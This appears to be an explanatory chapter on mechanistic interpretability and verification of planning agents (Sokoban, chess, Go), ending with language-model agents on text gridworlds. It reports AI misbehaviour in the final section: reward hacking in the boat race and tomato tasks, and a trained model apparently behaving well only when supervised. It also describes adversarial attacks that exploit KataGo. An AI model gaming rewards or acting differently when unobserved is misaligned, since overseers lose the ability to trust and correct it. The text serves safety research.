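Mini and colleagues found channels in the maze agent that track where the cheese is. Researchers have found something closer to a plan in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network's memory contains the moves the agent is going to make, sometimes dozens of steps ahead, and the researchers have worked out much of the mechanism that produces them.

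A Sokoban level is a warehouse of 8 by 8 squares with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent has to get every box onto a target. It can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so the agent can no longer finish the level unless that corner is a target. The rewards don't indicate this danger. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, so it is rewarded immediately for filling the nearest target, even if the box then blocks the only way to another target.

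In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to solve Sokoban puzzles. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the agent was given neither a model that predicts the next state nor a search program that tries out moves. The network's memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers stores 32 channels, with one number per channel for every square. A layer updates each square mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights across the board. The three layers run in sequence three times before each move, and each round is called a "tick". The memory carries over from one move to the next.

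After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of levels that were not in its training set. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96 per cent, and three networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved between 56 and 84 per cent.

### Extra time before the first move

A planning program usually finds better moves if it can search longer. Guez and colleagues tested whether this is true of the DRC by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On levels of medium difficulty, each of which a weaker network had failed ten times, the agents then solved about 5 per cent more. A simpler network without a board-shaped memory did not improve.

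This gain may come from the network having time to process the board, rather than from planning, because its memory is empty when a level begins. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed levels that help separate the two explanations. One box and its target are at the far end of a corridor. A second target is in the corridor's entrance, with a box next to it, and the agent starts beside this box. If the agent pushes this box onto the nearby target, it earns a point but blocks the corridor.

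To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when corridors were two squares long, two when they were ten squares long, and three when they were 14. This fits a search that works backward along the corridor, whereas a general delay in processing the board would not obviously depend on the corridor's length.

### Reading future pushes from the memory

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. They looked for these processes inside a DRC in three stages.

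They began with probes that predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will push a box off it later in the level and the direction in which the agent itself will step onto it. The possible answers for each are up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. They have 160 weights, far too few to work out a Sokoban level on their own.

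On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. For the answer "left", the score combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1. The table shows the range of scores across the four directions, using the second layer as an example.

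| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the board | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |
| One square of the memory | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the memory | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |

The memory contains much more information about the agent's future than a simple classifier can infer from the nearby board. Reading the neighbouring squares of the memory adds little, so the network stores the information about a square mostly at that square. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores an ordered list of moves, such as left, left, up, and rejected this hypothesis.

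In the second stage, they applied the probes to the whole board at every tick and drew the predictions as arrows. When they made the agent wait for five steps, which gives it 15 ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. Lines of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In the corridor levels, a path grew back from the far end. Once it reached the entrance, a push that moves the box out of the way replaced the planned push onto the nearby target.

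Such changes suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence for this stage is the weakest of the three. The researchers selected the examples, and a drawing of a changing plan doesn't prove why the plan changed. The plans also don't always improve when they could. In five example levels, a wall disappeared during play and opened a shorter route for a box. The plan switched to the new route in three of them and stayed the same in two.

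### Writing in a different plan

The third stage tested whether the agent's behaviour depends on the plan. For each possible answer, a probe has a vector w of 32 weights. To write an answer into a square, Bush and colleagues added this vector to the square's memory g:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers built 200 levels where the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 where it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Normally the agent takes the shorter option. They wrote "never" along the short route at every step, and wrote one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

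| What they changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often had a success rate of about 30 per cent, so part of the effect may come from merely disturbing the memory along the short route. The probes' vectors did much better in most cases, though the difference was modest for box routes in the first layer. After the edits, the arrows on the rest of the board also changed to match the new route, as expected if the network had replanned.

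Edits can also correct a bad plan. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent never succeeded without extra time. When Bush and colleagues edited its plan so that it would step into the corridor or push the first box aside, it solved levels it had otherwise failed, so a single correct arrow could replace several steps of computation.

### Channels that hold the path

A probe mixes 32 channels together, so it doesn't reveal how the network uses each one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another trained DRC and found that many single channels can be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. In 20 of them, a square is active if a box will move from there in a particular direction. Ten channels do the same for the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the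 path channels.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, up to about 50 moves ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of medium levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

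They also compared direct edits with probes by trying to make the agent take a different action of their choice in 10,000 game situations. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, against 82.5 per cent for a probe. For the agent's own moves, direct edits succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and a probe 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect the action.

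The network extends its plan through convolution kernels, the 3 by 3 grids of weights that connect channels. In a kernel that connects a "right" channel to itself, the large weight is off-centre, so an active square activates the next square in line. The network has such kernels for extending a path forward from a box and backward from a target. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, such as "down" to "right", which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so a path continues straight until something stops it. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the path. The kernels therefore encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game, although the network was trained without one.

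### One box and two routes

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the whole process in a level with one box, one target and two equally good routes. For example, if the target is two squares below the box and two squares to its right, the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down.

1. At the first tick, the board input activates a few squares of the "down" and "right" channels near the box and near the target.
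2. The kernels extend these pieces forward from the box and backward from the target, and the turning kernels join them at the corners. Both routes are now in the memory. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally active.
3. The two directions compete. On each square, a short-term direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others.
4. "Down" wins on the box's square. The kernels carry this result along the routes, and the route that starts with "right" fades.
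5. The agent's channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. They also find a way to that position. Further channels then pick out the move for the square where the agent is now.

A simplified example shows how a small lead grows in the third step. Each direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half the other's old value. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, the next values are 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The gap doubles each time. In the real network, "down" had won by the agent's second step because its channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

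The same kernels let the network abandon a dead end. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and erases it, so an alternative can replace it. In one large level, the researchers forced these negative values to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In tests on situations from 512 levels, this edit prevented the erasure 85.1 per cent of the time for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also come from the competition between directions, which may explain part of the difference.

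### How much remains unexplained

The best evidence for this account is that a change based on it helped the network solve larger levels. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer walls, and it fails on many larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the planned path fades after 10 to 15 squares, so they multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend the path by 1.2. This raised the largest size at which the network could solve a zigzag level from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. A larger factor could make the activations chaotic.

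They also found path channels and similar kernels in four other networks from separate training runs, so the mechanism isn't specific to one run. They believe that no one has described a network of similar complexity in more detail, and studies of look-ahead in chess networks have covered narrower mechanisms.

Even so, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The account doesn't explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. The labels are also approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves, the average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. They consider these figures lower bounds, because the prediction used only simple yes-or-no features.

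Taufeeque and colleagues document the agent's search well, but their evidence about its goal is weaker. Training rewards short solutions by giving a small penalty for every step. To test whether the network also prefers them, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. It seems to prefer whichever plan connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest. They conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that its objective differs slightly from the training reward. The claim about the objective rests largely on this artificial case, and one could also describe the preference as a side effect of how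 the search works.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other agents. A memory with the same layout as the board makes it easy to store a plan square by square, and Sokoban offers obvious places to start a search from both ends. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of Sokoban-playing network, as well as preliminary results for a DRC in a simple version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

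### What a proof would have to cover

A developer might want to prove that the agent never pushes a box into a corner that is not a target. For one level, a single test run of at most 120 steps is enough, because the game involves no chance and an agent that always takes its highest-scoring move can play the level in only one way. But if each of the 64 squares can be wall or floor, there are 2⁶⁴ layouts even before counting box positions, so a proof for all levels would have to work from the weights.

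The agent's memory makes verification much harder than for the ACAS Xu networks. In the corridor levels, the agent makes a fatal push if it moves at once but the right push if it waits first, even though the board is the same. A property of a single decision therefore has to hold for every memory the agent could have on that board. For a 10 by 10 grid, the three layers pass two sets of 9,600 numbers from one step to the next.

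One approach treats a whole run as a single long network without memory. For the DRC, a run of 120 steps would involve 1,080 layer updates. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Marzari and Marchesini (2026) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Another approach is to calculate a range for each number in the memory and check every combination within these ranges. This can cause false alarms because separate ranges don't capture how the numbers are related, which is also true for the hidden units of a ReLU network. For example, if two memory units between 0 and 1 always add up to 1, the verifier also checks the case where both equal 1, and it may report a collision that can't happen.

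Knowing the mechanism might help a verifier exclude impossible memories. For example, if the verifier could prove that a path channel is never positive on a wall, it could ignore every memory that breaks this rule. Such a rule is called an invariant because it holds at the start and remains true after every update. Taufeeque and colleagues describe strong tendencies of this kind but did not prove any invariants. Their mixed results for short-term channels suggest that simple rules may have exceptions. Marzari and Marchesini note that precise invariants are hard to find for nonlinear networks.

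### Estimating how often a policy with memory fails

Marzari and Marchesini give up on a strict proof and estimate how large a share of the possible memories leads to a bad action. Even this share is very hard to calculate exactly. They show that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle, while ordinary verification only has to determine whether there is one. Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

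1. While the agent trains, record each situation together with the contents of the agent's memory.
2. Train a classifier on these records to judge whether a given memory can occur in a given situation.
3. For the situation of interest, generate many random memories and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy with each accepted memory and count how often it chooses a bad action.

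The guarantee has the form "with 99 per cent confidence, the estimate is within ε of the true share". To keep the sampling error below ε with a probability of at least 1 - δ, the method needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

accepted memories, and a similar formula gives the number of test cases for the classifier. In one example, the total error may be five percentage points. The classifier's measured error uses up one point, the uncertainty about that measurement two, and the sampling two. For 99.9 per cent confidence overall, this takes about 10,400 samples for each of the two checks.

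They tested policies that use gated recurrent units, a common type of memory cell. In the navigation tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles but sees only the cells next to it. A bad action here is any that leads to a collision. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents have to push a large box together, and a bad action is failing to push when in position. Each figure is an average over ten trained policies, with the margin of error in percentage points at 99 per cent confidence.

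| Task | Memory units | Bad actions | Margin | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 by 4 | 4 | 1.42% | 1.0 | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8 by 8 | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 21.24% |
| Navigation, 16 by 16 | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 4.94% |
| Box-pushing, 10 by 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | – |
| Box-pushing, 20 by 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | – |

The last column shows how many false alarms impossible memories can cause. An exact method using the same classifier found 1.43 per cent on the smallest grid and 13.01 per cent on the next, close to RNN-ProVe's estimates. The exact method took more than 17 minutes on the 8 by 8 grid and did not finish within 45 minutes on the largest, while RNN-ProVe's estimates took a fraction of a second.

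The guarantee depends heavily on the classifier, which learns from memories that arose in training and so may reject one that occurs only after deployment. The error bound also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random memories as on its test data. In the navigation tasks, it accepted 11 to 13 per cent of the random memories. Marzari and Marchesini describe the possible memories as a set with fewer dimensions than the space around it, which random draws would almost never hit exactly, so the classifier must accept many memories that are only close to real ones. On the smallest grid, replacing the classifier with an exact test of which memories can occur hardly changed the result (1.44 per cent), but the larger grids had no such check.

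The percentages are also not accident rates, because they give every accepted memory equal weight, even though some may arise in almost every run and others hardly ever. Rare failures are as hard to measure here as with ordinary test runs, because a margin of error ten times smaller requires 100 times as many samples.

For teams, RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the worst result. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the team fails if any agent does. If two agents each fail independently in 1.7 per cent of cases, at least one fails in about 3.4 per cent. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when checking agents separately is enough to guarantee a team's safety.

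RNN-ProVe has been tested only on networks much smaller than the Sokoban agent's, with at most 32 memory units per agent compared with thousands in the DRC. Setting the DRC's units to random values would almost never produce the connected paths that Taufeeque and colleagues found, so a verifier would need a better way to generate realistic memories.

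## Chess and Go networks stronger than people

The researchers who studied the Sokoban agent could solve its levels themselves, so they could tell a good plan from a bad one. The best chess and Go programs play better than any person, so when one makes an odd move, an inspector often can't tell whether it is a mistake or an idea that people have missed.

Most of these programs follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network turns a position into move probabilities (the policy) and an estimate of the result (the value). Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore continuations before it picks a move. AlphaZero learns only from games against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value to match the games' results.

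### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network that has never seen a human game contains anything like human chess concepts. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that adds up hand-written scores for king safety, mobility, threats and so on. They also wrote 116 others, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. They then trained probes to predict these concepts from each of the network's 20 main layers, at many points during the network's training.

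Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a flexible probe might work out a concept by itself. To prevent this, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. They measured accuracy for numerical concepts with

r² = 1 - Σ(c - ĉ)² / Σ(c - c̄)²,

where c is the true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

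For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low at first, began to rise after 16,000 training steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 steps. Many other concepts became easier to detect around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search program.

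In the 12 positions where a probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because Stockfish's search handles it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

As with any probe, the network may not use what the probe finds. The probe may also have picked up something that merely tends to occur with the concept. Interventions are difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacker, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Having to choose the concepts in advance is a greater limit here, because a network that plays better than the people studying it may use concepts that people lack.

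### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that have no human name. They started with positions where two late versions of the network, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the search's best line of play with worse lines. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that satisfies

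v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the best line and a worse one. The vector stands for something that the best line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

1. **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, with training on random positions as a comparison. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
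2. **Is it new to people?** They calculated the main directions in the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its vector more accurately. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the concepts passed both filters. Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of them. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

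| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work.

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player solved only one more than before. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and because every player studied AlphaZero's solutions, the results don't show how much practice alone would have helped. The method also treats AlphaZero's preferred line as correct, so although it can teach people what the network does well, it can't show them where the network is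 wrong.

### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares.

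Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a smaller network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. To find out whether Leela's first move depends on the later one, they used a method called activation patching:

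1. Make a small change to the board that strongly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the smaller network's.
2. Run Leela on both boards and record the activations.
3. Run Leela on the original board again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 - p)), fall.

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Other than this square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive square in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

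One attention head often carries information from the second move's destination to the first move's. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the second move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

These results show that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The puzzle selection favoured difficult positions, especially sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where it lands elsewhere.

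Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was close to the limit. Cruz then studied positions with two roughly equal lines of play. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network compares them. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

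### Right moves that the last layers discard

Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output chose a different one. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters and found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

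The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. But 87.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they shifted the activations of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

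This supports the explanation, but puzzles often reward bold moves, so a bolder network would probably solve more of them anyway. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore be unrelated to discarded solutions.

On the forgotten puzzles, the search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move, so the reward signal doesn't explain the failure. Leela sometimes doesn't play a forced checkmate it has found, so a developer can't infer from the look-ahead mechanism that it always will.

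### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Because KataGo does not change, the game is an ordinary MDP for the adversary, so reinforcement learning can search for the policy that best exploits KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights.

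The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. A second adversary, trained with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

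The table shows the second adversary's results. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean more calculation per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Yet the adversary that beats KataGo plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have since beaten several other strong Go programs with the same strategy.

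Leike and colleagues had warned that tests cannot prove the absence of a problem, and KataGo is an example. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. If KataGo played 10,000 games without such a defeat, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such defeats below 0.03 per cent, but only against similar opponents, not against an adversary that seeks out positions ordinary games almost never reach.

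### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version with 32 visits, but after further training it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits. A test with only the known attack would therefore have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

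In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others: alternately training an adversary and a defender for nine rounds, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
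| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from six adversaries. The adversary that won 91 per cent of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others used variants of the ring attack. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096.

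Tseng and colleagues could search for violations only with another trained adversary, not a solver, so their nine rounds could not end with a proof as the counterexample loop of Chang and colleagues could. Their final defender lost just a few per cent of games to the adversary it had trained against, but this was weak evidence of how it would fare against attacks that nobody had found yet. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

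### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's activations. They compared a position containing a ring with one where changing a single stone breaks the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Training on attack positions had changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels are worth investigating, but the results don't explain the mistake without an intervention on them.

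KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. The transformer also lost, so the weakness does not require convolution, although a transformer could learn a similar local rule. Tseng and colleagues consider training by self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds such positions on purpose. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, but did not test this.

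The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions resist such attacks.

### Why a verifier could not have ruled this out

Nobody can calculate perfect play for the full game of Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A verifier would therefore have nothing to compare KataGo with when trying to prove the obvious property, that no opponent can get a better result against KataGo than against perfect play. This property is also almost certainly false. Wang and colleagues assumed from the start that KataGo had some weaknesses, but people were surprised by how easily a poor player could exploit one.

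A narrower property would be more useful, such as that KataGo never predicts a win when its opponent can decide the game by capturing a group on the next move. But nobody had a reason to specify this before the attack. The property is also open-loop, and a good evaluation one move before the capture usually comes too late to save the group. A closed-loop proof would have to cover KataGo's search and every sequence of moves by the opponent, and current closed-loop tools struggle with far smaller systems.

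Developers could still check small families of positions exhaustively. If they fix most of the board and vary ten points, each empty, black or white, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positions to check. But the result would hold only for that family. The defended networks of Tseng and colleagues failed on rings that differed from the familiar ones in size, location or the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human player.

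## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

KataGo only picks points on a board, whereas a language-model agent writes text, and a surrounding program carries out parts of that text as commands, for example to run code or open a web page. The agent's network is a transformer, like Leela's, but far bigger. One of the models below has 235 billion weights, compared with about 16,000 in a gridworld agent from 2017. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then apply reinforcement learning, often rewarding results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

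The result is still a policy. Given the history h of everything the agent has read and written, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. An action made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ has the probability

π(x₁…xₙ | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | h, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | h, x₁…xₙ₋₁).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible histories of 1,000 tokens, and agents work with much longer histories. When a history exceeds the network's length limit, the agent writes a summary and continues from it, which is called compaction. Nobody can write down the transition rule, because the environment may include the open internet and the people who use it.

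Most of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called the chain of thought, gives inspectors one new source of evidence.

### The 2017 gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao turned the nine environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and gave them to four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which ("Thinking") reasons at length before each move. The prompt contained the grid as characters, the agent's identity and the available moves. It did not mention goals, rewards or dangers, partly so that the models would not recognise a published test and imitate the safe answer. Each model played 100 episodes per environment, each up to 50 steps long, and at each step could see its previous four steps.

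In the table, the first number is the average reward and the second is the hidden performance. The last four environments have only one number because the two are identical there.

| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 15 / 0 | 28 / 13 | 22 / 5 | 26 / 12 |
| Off-switch | -47 / -46 | -33 / -18 | -9 / 30 | -2 / 41 |
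| Box that can get stuck | 37 / 29 | 41 / 35 | 42 / 34 | 32 / 23 |
| Boat race | -19 / -14 | 9 / 13 | -20 / -9 | 24 / 48 |
| Tomato watering | 11 / 4 | 13 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 4 |
| Island with water | 44 | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| Lava world | -35 | -34 | -55 | -7 |
| Friend and foe | 22 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| Whisky (a drink that makes moves random) | 44 | 48 | 45 | 44 |

In the boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off an arrow tile until time ran out, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3 Thinking completed laps. In the tomato environment, a bucket makes all the plants look watered, and both GPT models received far more reward than they should have for the watering they actually did.

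Qwen3 Thinking got the best off-switch score because it mistook the interruption tile, which the grid shows as the letter I, for an object to collect and walked straight into it. When the interruption stopped it, the model wrote in its reasoning that the object "must have been picked up". Its behaviour was exactly what the designers wanted, and only the written reasoning reveals the mistake.

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps between reward and performance as reward hacking. But a model that doesn't know the goal may be guessing, so they also told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its performance rose from -9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3 Thinking reached without instructions. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause. The evidence is weak, since the instruction added 31 points and the remaining gap between the two models is only 26. The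 lava world also tests something different here, because these models had never trained on the original map and had no memorised route to repeat. GPT-5-mini failed in one episode because it misjudged its position and moved up while it was still beneath a lava tile.

### What reward training added

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on four of the environments. Their algorithm, GRPO, runs four episodes from the same start and reinforces those that score above the four's average. If all four episodes use the same shortcut, GRPO can't reinforce a safer route, because the model hasn't tried one.

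Training worked in the lava world for models of every size. In the boat race, every model settled on the back-and-forth trick. On the island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending an episode quickly loses fewer points than wandering. In one training run, the largest model found the real goal. Assigning credit more finely to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer history and adding randomness didn't remove the failures.

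In the absent-supervisor environment, the 14-billion-weight model reached a reward of about 40 and a performance of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as the same exploit as in the smaller models, but the larger model appears to have behaved differently when supervised. If half the episodes are supervised, an agent that always crosses the yellow tile can average a reward of at most (17 + 47)/2 = 32. An agent that crosses only when unsupervised averages a reward of (41 + 47)/2 = 44 and a performance of (41 + 17)/2 = 29. The trained model earned more than 32, so it must have avoided the tile in many of the supervised episodes. It had apparently learned, in part, to behave well only when supervised, as A2C and Rainbow did in 2017. The run stopped before training had fully converged, so the model's final behaviour might differ.

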